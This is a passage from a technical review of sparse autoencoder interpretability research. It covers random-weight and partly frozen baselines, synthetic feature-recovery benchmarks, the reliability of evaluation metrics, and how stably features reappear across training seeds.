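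Entropy is a rough guide to abstractness. The control shows that a meaningless feature can have high entropy, and a feature with low entropy isn't necessarily trivial. In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. A feature that fires on "the" only in mathematical prose would have an entropy near zero, but unlike a simple word detector, it depends on the surrounding text. Heap and colleagues call their entropy analysis preliminary.

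### Features of the text and features of the model

Heap and colleagues interpret their results mainly as a warning about the scores. Researchers have used high average scores as evidence that an SAE recovers what a model computes. But a random model has no learned computation to recover, so a score that is equally high for a random model can't be evidence that an SAE has recovered learned computation.

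The team also acknowledges another interpretation, in which the fuzzing scores are accurate because the feature labelled "record" does fire on "record". On this interpretation, the feature is real but describes the text that passes through the model, and any network that represents different words differently would have a similar one.

The two readings are compatible, and which matters more depends on how the feature is used. Even if training did not produce this feature, a researcher can use it to find every mention of records in a corpus. But a feature that responds to the word "lie" would not show whether a model represents its own statements as false, because that requires evidence about the model.

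Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, give the second reading a mathematical basis. A topic model treats each document as a mixture of themes. In their version, a document's vector *x* is the sum of many small contributions, each pointing along the direction of some theme, plus random noise with variance σ². The strength of each theme is unknown. Under certain assumptions, the most probable strengths *a*ₖ are those that minimize

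$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert x - Wa \rVert^2 + \beta \sum_k a_k$$

where the columns of *W* are the theme directions and β reflects how strong themes usually are. Multiplying by 2σ² gives a squared error plus a penalty on total activation, which is the SAE loss with λ = 2σ²β. An SAE trained on document vectors is therefore estimating the mixture of themes in each document. The derivation doesn't depend on how a network produced *x*, so it applies to a random network as well as a trained one.

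Girrbach and Akata conclude that SAE features are better understood as themes in a dataset than as mechanisms that people can steer. Their SAEs make good topic models. In a test on five text collections, with 50 topics per collection, a language model saw five words from a topic plus one intruder and tried to pick out the intruder. It succeeded 54% of the time for the SAE topics and 45% for the best of eight other methods. Guessing would succeed 17% of the time.

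The derivation shows only that the SAE loss suits data made of themes. The same loss also suits a model that stores its own concepts as directions and adds them up, which is why researchers adopted it. The derivation assumes that themes vary independently, but absorption arises because some concepts always occur together. Girrbach and Akata also worked with vectors for whole documents, not the activations of single tokens in a running language model. Turning up the Golden Gate Bridge feature made Claude describe itself as the bridge, which would be hard to explain if the feature were only a theme in the text. Until someone has intervened on a feature, it is sensible to call it a theme by default.

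Trained and random models also appear to yield different features even where their scores agree. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared SAEs from a trained Pythia-70M and a randomized one, using the same text collection and dictionary settings as Heap and colleagues. The two sets of features were only slightly similar, and simple features for single tokens could account for that similarity.

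### The one-layer model with shuffled weights

Bricken and colleagues ran a similar check in 2023 on the one-layer model in which they found the Arabic-script feature. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix, which keeps the trained values but puts them in the wrong places, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Many of the SAE's features fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or mathematical typesetting, and the team couldn't find a sensible interpretation for them.

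Heap and colleagues write that automatic scores discriminated effectively between the trained and random models in this study. In the study's appendix, however, when Claude predicted activations from labels, the randomized model's features had the higher median score, but only because so many of them were single-token features. These fired on the same token even at their weakest, which made them very easy to predict, even more so than the trained model's single-token features. Among the remaining features, the trained model's scored higher, and the randomized model's did about as badly as ordinary neurons with several meanings.

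The trained model also did better on two other tests. It scored higher in human ratings, partly because raters considered whether a feature's effect on the output matched its label. An automatic test checked only that effect, by having Claude use a feature's label to judge which tokens the feature would make more likely to come next. Median accuracy was 74% for the trained model and about 50%, or chance, for the randomized one. An SAE receives only the activations, not what the rest of the model does with them, so Bricken and colleagues argue that a sensible effect on the output must come from the model and not merely from the text.

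The result is evidence that the one-layer model learned its Arabic feature. That feature responds to many different tokens, and there is no reason for those tokens to share a direction when the weights are shuffled. But the evidence is indirect, because the team compared whole dictionaries and didn't test the Arabic feature separately.

### Chess and the choice of test

The outcome of a random-weights check also depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the image test with pictures that contained two objects, only one of which determined the right answer. Guided backpropagation had failed the original check but passed this one. It highlighted the object that mattered when applied to the trained model and gave a visibly different result for the random one. When a picture contains only one object, a method that traces its outline may look right for almost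 any model.

SAEs trained on ordinary text have the same difficulty, because many features need only recognize a word. Chess is harder in this respect. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studied a small language model trained on 16 million games, written as lists of moves such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". The model is never shown a board, but it predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and earlier work had shown that its activations encode the position of the pieces.

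The team wrote down 768 facts in advance, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. For each fact, they found the feature that detected it best, measured by F1, and then averaged these scores. A feature that only recognizes a move does badly on this test. For example, if a knight stays on f3 for 20 moves and the feature fires only on "Nf3", the move that brought it there, the feature's recall is 5% and its F1 is about 0.10, even with no false positives.

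According to Heap and colleagues, SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from the trained chess model than from one with random weights. They suggest this is because a rare word usually corresponds to a distinct meaning, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. Karvonen and colleagues also scored features differently, testing for facts chosen beforehand rather than for labels written to fit each feature. Without a study that changes only the domain or only the scoring, it isn't clear which made the difference.

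A similar test for language would need concepts that can't be identified from a single word. It would also be fairer to compare each trained feature with random-model features of similar entropy. These comparisons randomize the language model but not the SAE, whereas Korznikov and colleagues keep the trained model and freeze parts of the SAE at random values.

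## Dictionaries whose directions were frozen at random

When Korznikov and colleagues fixed part of each SAE at its random starting values, the SAEs still scored close to fully trained ones on several standard measures. The team also trained SAEs on artificial data, whose true features are known exactly, unlike those of a language model.

### Features planted in artificial data

Each artificial activation vector has 100 numbers. The team drew 3,200 random directions *f*ᵢ to serve as the true features, and added up a few of them at a time:

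$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i$$

Here *b*ᵢ is 1 if feature *i* is present and 0 if it is absent, and *c*ᵢ is its strength, usually close to 1. About 20 features are present in an average vector. The team trained SAEs with 3,200 features on these vectors. They counted a true feature as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two directions that agree exactly and 0 for two at right angles.)

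In the more realistic version of the test, some features are thousands of times as common as others. TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the true features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9%, although they explained about 71% of the variance. BatchTopK keeps the strongest features across a whole batch of vectors, JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

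The uneven frequency of features helps explain the gap between 71% and 9%. BatchTopK and JumpReLU recovered almost exclusively the most common features. With the frequencies that the team used, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. Counting features therefore makes the failure look larger than counting occurrences would. But a rare feature may be the one a researcher needs, as with refusal in the SAE trained on the Pile.

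In the other version of the test, all 3,200 features were equally common. BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three features, and differences in frequency can't explain why they missed the rest. An SAE can evidently rebuild vectors fairly well from directions other than the ones used to create them.

This test is also extremely hard, though. Suppose an SAE had all 3,200 correct directions and read each feature's strength by projecting the vector onto its direction. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√100 = 0.1, so each feature that is present disturbs every other reading by about 0.1. Twenty such disturbances combine to about √20 × 0.1 = 0.45. A feature that is present should read about 1, but some 40 absent features would also read 1 or more by chance, so no threshold could separate them from the 20 that are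 present. Failure under these conditions is weak evidence about a language model, whose activation vectors have thousands of dimensions.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test and, in this respect, an easier one. It has 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 present at a time. By the same rough calculation, the disturbance is about 0.21, and the chance that at least one absent feature would read 1 or more is only about 2%.

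The data in SynthSAEBench also look more like language. Korznikov and colleagues made their features independent of one another, but most of the features in SynthSAEBench form trees, with "golden retriever" under "dog" and "dog" under "animal", for example. A specific feature can appear only together with the general one above it, and this arrangement produces absorption.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave their SAEs only 4,096 features, reasoning that a real model has more features than any dictionary. They checked how well each learned feature detected the true feature nearest to it. The best design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression, trained on the correct labels, reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the vectors contained information that the SAEs failed to extract. Letting more features fire at once raised the SAEs' recall but lowered their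 precision, the share of firings that were correct.

Explained variance was a poor guide to feature recovery here too. A design called Matching Pursuit, which picks one feature at a time and subtracts it before picking the next, explained the most variance but recovered features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the true features in fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose while its recovery got worse. They conclude that Matching Pursuit exploits accidental overlaps between directions.

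Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench. With 100 features active per vector, TopK explained 95% of the variance, and the average cosine between true features and their closest learned ones was 0.83. BatchTopK explained 89%, with an average cosine of 0.49. Matryoshka came last, although it came first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's comparison, so the ranking of designs depends on the set-up and the measure. TopK's advantage may not extend to language models, since restricted TopK dictionaries again scored close to the trained one on Gemma.

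### Three restricted dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues restricted either the decoder, which holds the features' directions, or the encoder, which determines where they fire:

- **Frozen decoder:** every direction keeps its random starting value, and only the encoder and the constant vector learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
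- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights keep their random values, so training can adjust only the threshold above which each feature fires and the direction it adds.

These baselines and ordinary SAEs were trained on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, using 500 million tokens of web text. The dictionaries had 73,728 features for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama.

The team compared them on four measures. *Explained variance* measures how well a dictionary rebuilds the activation vectors. For *auto-interpretability*, GPT-4o-mini uses a feature's label to distinguish 50 texts that activate the feature from 50 random ones that don't. The score is its accuracy, averaged over 200 features. *Sparse probing* finds the single feature that best separates one kind of text, such as texts about a certain profession, from other texts. The score is that feature's accuracy, and guessing would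 give 0.5. *Causal editing* replaces some feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A dictionary scores well if the model then places Paris in Japan but still completes "People in Paris speak" with "French".

These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma, with about 160 features active per token:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Auto-interpretability | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
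|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | About 30% of features above 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline in the study matches the trained SAE on every measure. The abstract reports that the baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on auto-interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing, but the probing and editing figures come from different baselines. The soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE on editing and falls behind on probing, while the frozen decoder matches it on probing and falls behind on editing.

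### What training still improved

In less quoted results from the appendix, Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons on each measure between a trained SAE and a restricted one, with three training runs of each. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, in 21 on probing and in 20 on editing. If training made no difference, only one or two comparisons in each set of 30 would reach significance by chance.

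Many of the comparisons in which the trained SAE was not significantly better involved the soft-frozen decoder. The trained SAE was significantly better than that decoder in only two of six comparisons on probing and none of six on editing. Against dictionaries with a completely frozen part, it was significantly better in 19 of 24 comparisons on probing and 20 of 24 on editing. Three runs are too few to detect a small difference, so the non-significant results do not show that the dictionaries were equally good.

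When the probe used five features instead of one, the trained SAE in the table was right 85% of the time and the best baseline 80%. This five-point gap means the baseline made about a third more errors.

The editing score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing gets 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. In Gemma's layer 19 and in Llama, even the fully trained SAEs scored only between 0.51 and 0.53. One of the frozen-decoder dictionaries for Llama explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.49 on editing. The test therefore barely distinguishes a working dictionary from a broken one in those two settings. Only the layer in the table, where the trained SAE scored 0.72, gives a meaningful comparison.

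The editing test also trains a mask that chooses which features to swap. A good score therefore shows that some set of features can change the fact, but it doesn't check any single feature's label.

Some of the gaps are also close to the noise in the measures. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the standard tests five times on a single unchanged SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Two single-run scores on one-feature probing had to differ by 0.035 to be reliably different. The gap between 0.72 and 0.69 is about that size, though Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three runs. A newer version of the probing test uses 113 datasets instead of five, which reduced the necessary difference to 0.004. Running the frozen baselines on this version would show much more clearly how much training helps.

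### How random a soft-frozen direction is

The soft-frozen decoder is the most successful baseline, but it is also the least random. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room to learn. Let *s* be a feature's starting direction and *t* an unrelated target at right angles to it. Training can move the feature to

$$d = 0.8\,s + 0.6\,t$$

This direction has length 1, because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Its cosine is 0.8 with the start, as the rule requires, and 0.6 with the target. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of 1/√2304, or about 0.02. The rule therefore allows a feature to align with a concept about 30 times as well as it would by chance. Two features with unrelated starts could also move towards each other until their cosine was 0.96.

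Korznikov and colleagues argue that soft-frozen features can't align with meaningful directions. They calculate that the chance that an arbitrary target has a cosine of at least 0.8 with any of the 73,728 starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The calculation is right, but it rules out only close alignment, and a feature with a cosine of 0.6 may still be quite useful.

They also tried stricter limits. For each limit, the table adds the highest cosine it allows with an unrelated target. The last row gives results for a frozen decoder with the same kind of random start.

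| Minimum cosine with the start | Possible cosine with an unrelated target | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | About 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The last row matters more than the small change in probing and editing between 0.80 and 0.95, which the team emphasizes. It shows that letting each direction turn by up to 18 degrees, the limit at 0.95, raises explained variance from 0.43 to 0.69 and editing from 0.56 to 0.68. Much of what the decoder learns is in these small turns, so a soft-frozen dictionary is better described as partly trained than as random.

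The team chose this baseline after watching an ordinary SAE train. After 5% of the training, the SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, yet most of its directions were still close to where they had started. The team suggests that SAEs improve mainly by making small adjustments to random directions, not by discovering new ones. If that is right, a limit of 0.8 barely restricts training, and the soft-frozen dictionary should not do much worse than the ordinary one.

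Probing and auto-interpretability hardly depend on the decoder. They use only where features fire, which the encoder determines, and the encoder trains freely in both frozen-decoder baselines. A feature can therefore learn to fire on expressions of kindness, and get an accurate label, while the direction it adds to the reconstruction remains mostly random.

These baselines therefore show that a good label is weak evidence about a feature's direction, not that random features get good labels. This matters most for steering, which uses the direction itself. In the example above, the random start would make up 64% of the steering vector's squared length.

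### What a random encoder shows

The frozen encoder is the closer match to the random BERT directions in which readers found so many patterns. Each feature projects the activation vector onto a random direction and fires if the result exceeds a threshold. Training sets the threshold but not the direction.

About 30% of these features had auto-interpretability scores above 0.7. Guessing on 100 texts gives an average score of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so 0.7 is four standard deviations above chance, too far for luck in the scoring to explain. As with BERT, the more likely explanation is that similar texts have similar activation vectors. The test is also lenient, because it compares activating texts with random ones and includes no near misses.

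A score just above 0.7 for a single feature is therefore no evidence that training found anything. Comparing whole dictionaries is more favourable to SAEs, because the trained SAE's features averaged 0.90, while about 70% of the frozen encoder's features scored 0.7 or lower. Training the encoder clearly makes features easier to describe, even if the choice of decoder directions matters little for this score.

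On probing, the frozen encoder scored 0.64, against 0.72 for the trained SAE and 0.5 for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the frozen encoder's above-chance score to the size of its dictionary. Among 73,728 random projections, a few will line up with almost any concept. A researcher who searches a trained dictionary for "the deception feature" and takes the best match can also end up with a chance alignment. To judge that match, the researcher would have to compare it with the best match from a search of just as many random projections.

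### How to draw a random direction

The result of such a comparison depends on how the experimenter draws the random directions. The simplest way is to draw one number per dimension from a standard normal distribution and scale the resulting vector to length 1. Every direction is then equally likely, so researchers call this a uniform or isotropic draw.

Real activation vectors are not spread out evenly. They vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, and the covariance matrix Σ of the activations records this pattern. To match it, the experimenter finds a matrix *A* with *AA*ᵀ = Σ, draws a list *g* of independent normal numbers as before, and computes

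$$v = \frac{Ag}{\lVert Ag \rVert}$$

Suppose a space has 2,000 dimensions, and the activations have a variance of 100 along 100 of them and 1 along the other 1,900. The variance of the activations averages about 6 along a uniform random direction and about 84 along a covariance-matched one. The uniform direction mostly measures dimensions in which the activations vary little. An SAE trained to reconstruct the activations will place its features where the variance is high, so it can beat a uniform baseline without having found any concepts.

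Daniel (2024), an online write-up, measured this difference in GPT-2 by pushing activation vectors along various directions and recording how much the model's predictions changed. Covariance-matched directions had a significantly larger effect than uniform ones. SAE directions also always had a larger effect than uniform ones, but whether they had a larger effect than covariance-matched directions depended on the type of SAE and on how many features were active at once.

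Daniel took the difference between two covariance-matched draws, which cancels the constant part that all activation vectors share. Earlier experiments had pushed each vector towards a random one. This partly erases what the vector already contains, and the erasure has a large effect by itself, so that baseline was too hard to beat. A third option is the difference between two real activation vectors from other texts. If activations are sums of features, this difference is a mixture of genuine features, some with a negative sign. In GPT-2, its effect was only slightly larger than that of the covariance-matched difference.

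Matching the covariance doesn't always make a baseline stronger. When Korznikov and colleagues switched from uniform to covariance-matched directions, explained variance rose from 0.43 to 0.57 for the frozen decoder in the first table but fell from 0.48 to 0.11 for the frozen encoder. They used whichever version did better for each baseline, which is sensible because a weak null baseline would make the SAE look better than it is. For a test of one labelled feature, it would also be fair to set the random direction's threshold so that the direction fires as often as the feature.

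### The protocol and the responses to it

Korznikov and colleagues recommend four steps for anyone who claims that a new SAE design learns meaningful features:

1. Train all three baselines alongside the new SAE, with the same data and settings. Use covariance-matched directions for the frozen decoder and uniform ones for the other two.
2. Evaluate the SAE and the baselines on the same measures used to support the claim.
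3. Repeat the training with several seeds where possible, to check that the gaps are stable.
4. Interpret the gap on each measure separately, without combining them into one pass or fail.

The protocol sets no minimum margin for beating a baseline. It also treats the three baselines alike, although beating a frozen encoder shows something quite different from beating a soft-frozen decoder.

The team describes the work as a contribution to evaluation standards, "not a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm". The abstract of the February 2026 version concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms. The later version, listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, concludes more narrowly that current evaluation metrics can't show that SAEs have learned meaningful features. The baseline results support the narrower conclusion much better, since a dictionary may be good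 even if a partly random one can satisfy the same measure.

Chanin's audit is the closest thing to a published reply, though Chanin presents it as complementary and does not dispute the results. It tests the measures directly by checking whether they rise when an SAE recovers more of the planted features in SynthSAEBench. Across 35 SAEs, sparse probing scores mostly did. But the scores saturated when probes could use 16 features to detect a single planted one. Nearly every SAE then scored above 0.99, even though their average cosine similarity with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. This could be one reason trained and restricted dictionaries look so similar on easy tasks.

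Another common measure, Spurious Correlation Removal, did worse. It checks whether deleting a few features can remove a classifier's bias, such as a tendency to assume that doctors are men. Chanin built a perfect dictionary from the true features, and it scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Auto-interpretability can't be checked this way because the artificial vectors have no text to label.

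Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, describes a test that frozen decoders fail. Li paired each feature of an SAE trained on an image model with its closest counterpart in a second dictionary, removed each of them from the running model in turn, and checked whether the two removals changed the output in nearly the same way. None of 3,200 pairs passed in any of three settings when the second dictionary had a frozen decoder, compared with between 12% and 70% when it was fully trained.

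The frozen decoder was almost certain to fail for geometric reasons. For two removals to agree this closely at the layer where they happen, the directions need a cosine of at least 0.87. The closest of 6,144 random directions in a 768-dimensional space typically has a cosine of about 0.14, and a soft-frozen direction would probably be below the threshold too. The test is still useful because it examines the directions that probing and auto-interpretability leave out. But 30% to 88% of the pairs between two fully trained dictionaries also failed it, even though those dictionaries differed only in their random starting weights.

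## The same dictionary trained again from another random start

A number called the seed sets an SAE's random starting weights. If a feature belongs to the language model and not just to one training run, it should appear again in a run with another seed. Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs on the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. In dictionaries of 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs.

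*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), however, had reported that SAE training was robust to the seed, and Paulo and Belrose cite earlier figures of over 90% for GPT-2. The earlier dictionaries were smaller than the Llama ones and used a ReLU with a sparsity penalty instead of TopK.

### Matching features across runs

The features in a dictionary have no natural order, so feature 12 in one run has no particular relation to feature 12 in another. The simplest way to compare runs is to pair each feature with the one in the other run whose direction has the highest cosine similarity, but several features may then share a partner. Suppose one run has features at 0° and 50° in a plane, and the other has features at 30° and 80°. Both features of the first run are then paired with the feature at 30°.

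The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Pairing 50° with 30° and 0° with 80° gives 0.94 + 0.17 = 1.11. Pairing 0° with 30° and 50° with 80° gives 0.87 + 0.87 = 1.73, so the algorithm returns the second pairing.

Paulo and Belrose ran the algorithm once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder weights. They counted a feature as shared only if both runs paired it with the same feature in the other dictionary and both cosines were at least 0.7. By this rule, two dictionaries of 32,768 features for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. Nearest-neighbour matching gave almost the same figure.

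The threshold matters more, because two runs can learn the same direction and still fail to match. Suppose the model has a direction *t*, and each run learns it with a cosine of *c* and an error unrelated to the other run's error. The two learned directions then have a cosine of *c*² with each other. If each has a cosine of 0.8 with *t*, their cosine with each other is 0.64, and they count as different features. To count as the same feature, each would need a cosine of about 0.84 with *t*.

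A similarity threshold of 0.7 rules out chance matches. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) randomly rotated one of two dictionaries, which preserves the angles between its features but destroys any real correspondence with the other dictionary, and no pair reached 0.7. But the threshold probably also excludes many imperfect copies. In Paulo and Belrose's Pythia dictionaries, pairs on which the encoder and decoder agreed averaged a similarity of 0.72, barely above the threshold.

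Studies also count different things, so their percentages are hard to compare. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average of each feature's highest cosine, the share of features whose highest cosine exceeds 0.7, and the stricter count that Paulo and Belrose use.

### The chance that a feature reappears

Paulo and Belrose then trained nine SAEs, and about 35% of features appeared in only one of them. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in each of the other eight runs, only 0.58⁸, or 1.3%, would be missing from all eight. Features must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to reappear in another run.

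Gerasimov and colleagues estimated this chance for each feature separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and *k* = 64, took one as the anchor and computed

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other runs with a match for feature } i}{95}$$

A match for feature *i* is any feature in another run whose decoder direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 with that of feature *i*. A feature is called *stable* if it has a match in at least 95% of runs and *unstable* if it has one in at most 5%. The average chance of a match was about 75%, with many features near 100%, a smaller group near zero and relatively few in between.

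The type of SAE made a large difference:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 3.8% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 11.8% |

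HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of *k*. The ReLU dictionaries were the most stable but rebuilt the activations least well. However, a dictionary can be more stable without rebuilding the activations less well. JumpReLU explained as much variance as TopK with *k* = 80 and had a third as many unstable features.

Higher values of *k* made TopK features less stable in all three studies. Lim and colleagues trained three SAEs on Pythia-70M for each of three values of *k*. At *k* = 64, 64% of features reappeared in both other runs, compared with 56% at 128 and 3% at 256. Most features at 256 never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16% reappeared.

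The effect of dictionary size is less clear. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less between runs. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the share of unstable features rose from 6% to 47% in one layer of Pythia-160M but fell from 22% to 9% in one layer of GPT-2.

### What stable and unstable features do

In GPT-2, unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one to compensate. Removing the stable features still worsened both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions far more.

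Stable and unstable features also had different kinds of labels. A typical label was "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words" for an unstable feature and "the phrase 'so as to' and similar constructions" for a stable one. Among features whose labels scored above 0.7, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. Given only the label, GPT-5 correctly classified the feature as stable or unstable in 88 of 100 test cases.

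So most of what a dictionary contributes on ordinary text comes from features that other runs would also find. But both measures of damage average over all tokens, so they give little weight to rare features, which may be the ones a researcher needs.

Unstable features can still be useful. When Gerasimov and colleagues started a dictionary from the features most likely to return, training made some of them less likely to return, which suggests that the less stable directions help with reconstruction. However, a dictionary started from the features least likely to return and trained briefly reconstructed activations worse than one trained from random weights for the same time.

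### Two sets of axes for one plane

Two SAEs can describe the same plane using different directions, just as you can describe a position on a map equally well in terms of north and east or north-east and north-west. Suppose the first run learns four features in a plane, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). It needs the opposite directions because activations can't be negative. The second run learns the same directions turned by 45°, which are (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) and their opposites.

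Take the activation vector (3, 1). In the first run, it is

$$3 \times (1, 0) + 1 \times (0, 1)$$

In the second run, it is

$$2.83 \times (0.71, 0.71) + 1.41 \times (0.71, -0.71) = (2, 2) + (1, -1)$$

Both reconstructions are exact and use two features, and the same is true for almost every other vector in the plane. Yet each feature's best match in the other run has a cosine of only 0.707. The runs therefore share all their features at a threshold of 0.70 and none at 0.72, though the plane is the same in both. In three dimensions, two sets of axes can be oriented so that no axis in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any axis in the other.

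The example also suggests why TopK features are less stable. Suppose that the data lie only along the first run's axes, so that a typical vector is (3, 0). The first run rebuilds it with one feature at 3, and the second with two features at 2.12 each. A sparsity penalty would favour the first run, because its total activation is 3 rather than 4.24. A TopK SAE with *k* = 2 has no such penalty, so both sets of axes give the same loss, even though the first matches the structure of the data much better. Raising *k* allows more such ties.

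Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs still recovered much of the plane itself.

The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear. The directions that best summarize one run's unstable features also summarize another run's well, but this shared subspace has far more dimensions than a plane. Its effective rank, a count of dimensions that gives less weight to those barely used, is about 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for stable features. A subspace that large would contain around 60% of the squared length of a random direction, so some overlap between runs is inevitable. A classifier trained to recognize unstable features from their directions alone provides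 better evidence. It reached an F1 score of about 0.7 and did almost as well on a run that wasn't used to train it. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

Lim and colleagues found that features with many close neighbours tended to be more stable. They had expected the opposite, since a crowded region offers more choice of axes. They also checked whether stable features match only because some direction in a crowded region is always near enough. The activations of matched features had a median correlation of 0.90, while those of a feature and its second-best match had a median of at most 0.03, so crowding doesn't explain the matches. The check covered only features that returned, so it doesn't refute the account of unstable features.

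### Similar scores from different features

In the main GPT-2 setting, more training reduced the share of unstable features at first, but the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. These runs all used the text in the same order, which probably makes their features easier to match.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million activation vectors and used Paulo and Belrose's strict rule to compare each with a reference trained on 500 million. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. The benchmark scores are for a dictionary of 16,384 features, with about 80 active per token. *Loss recovered* is 1 if the model predicts the next token as well from the reconstruction as from its own activations.

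| Training vectors | Features shared with the reference | Loss recovered | Auto-interpretability | One-feature probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 0.979 | 0.815 | 0.732 |
| 25 million | 17% | 0.985 | 0.833 | 0.787 |
| 50 million | 29% | 0.985 | 0.835 | 0.729 |
| 500 million | – | 0.987 | 0.821 | 0.765 |

A dictionary trained on 1% of the data scored nearly as well on benchmarks as the reference dictionary but shared almost none of its features. Similar scores are therefore very weak evidence that two dictionaries contain the same features.

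The 2% depends heavily on the threshold, though. At 5 million vectors, the encoder and decoder gave the same partner for 67% of features, so most had a recognizable counterpart that pointed in a somewhat different direction. On Pythia-160M with 50 million vectors, Ghosh and colleagues report that 62% of BatchTopK features were shared at a threshold of 0.3, 38% at 0.5 and 15% at 0.7. ReLU dictionaries again agreed more. On Gemma, their strict share rose from 28% at 5 million vectors to 47% at 50 million.

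This experiment probably didn't vary the seed. Ghosh and colleagues publish three matched pairs, and in two of them the feature has the same number in both dictionaries. With thousands of features, that would be very unlikely unless the runs had started from the same weights. Runs with different seeds might well agree less. It is also hard to know how far 29% is from the best possible figure without a second reference trained on another 500 million vectors.

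The choice of data mattered as well as the amount. Ghosh and colleagues compared random sampling with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the activation vector farthest from those already chosen. Farthest-point sampling gave higher auto-interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons, but worse reconstructions. Part of the reason may be that its dictionaries had fewer active features per token, 51 to 58 instead of about 80 in the Gemma setting in the table. Fewer active features generally went with higher auto-interpretability scores in this study. With random sampling at 5 million vectors, for example, the score was 0.815 with 80 active features and 0.758 with 160.

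### Reappearance as a test of a feature

A feature's return in nearly every run is better evidence that it reflects something the model learned than a good label is. In the GPT-2 with random weights, where labels could still score well, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable features fell sharply.

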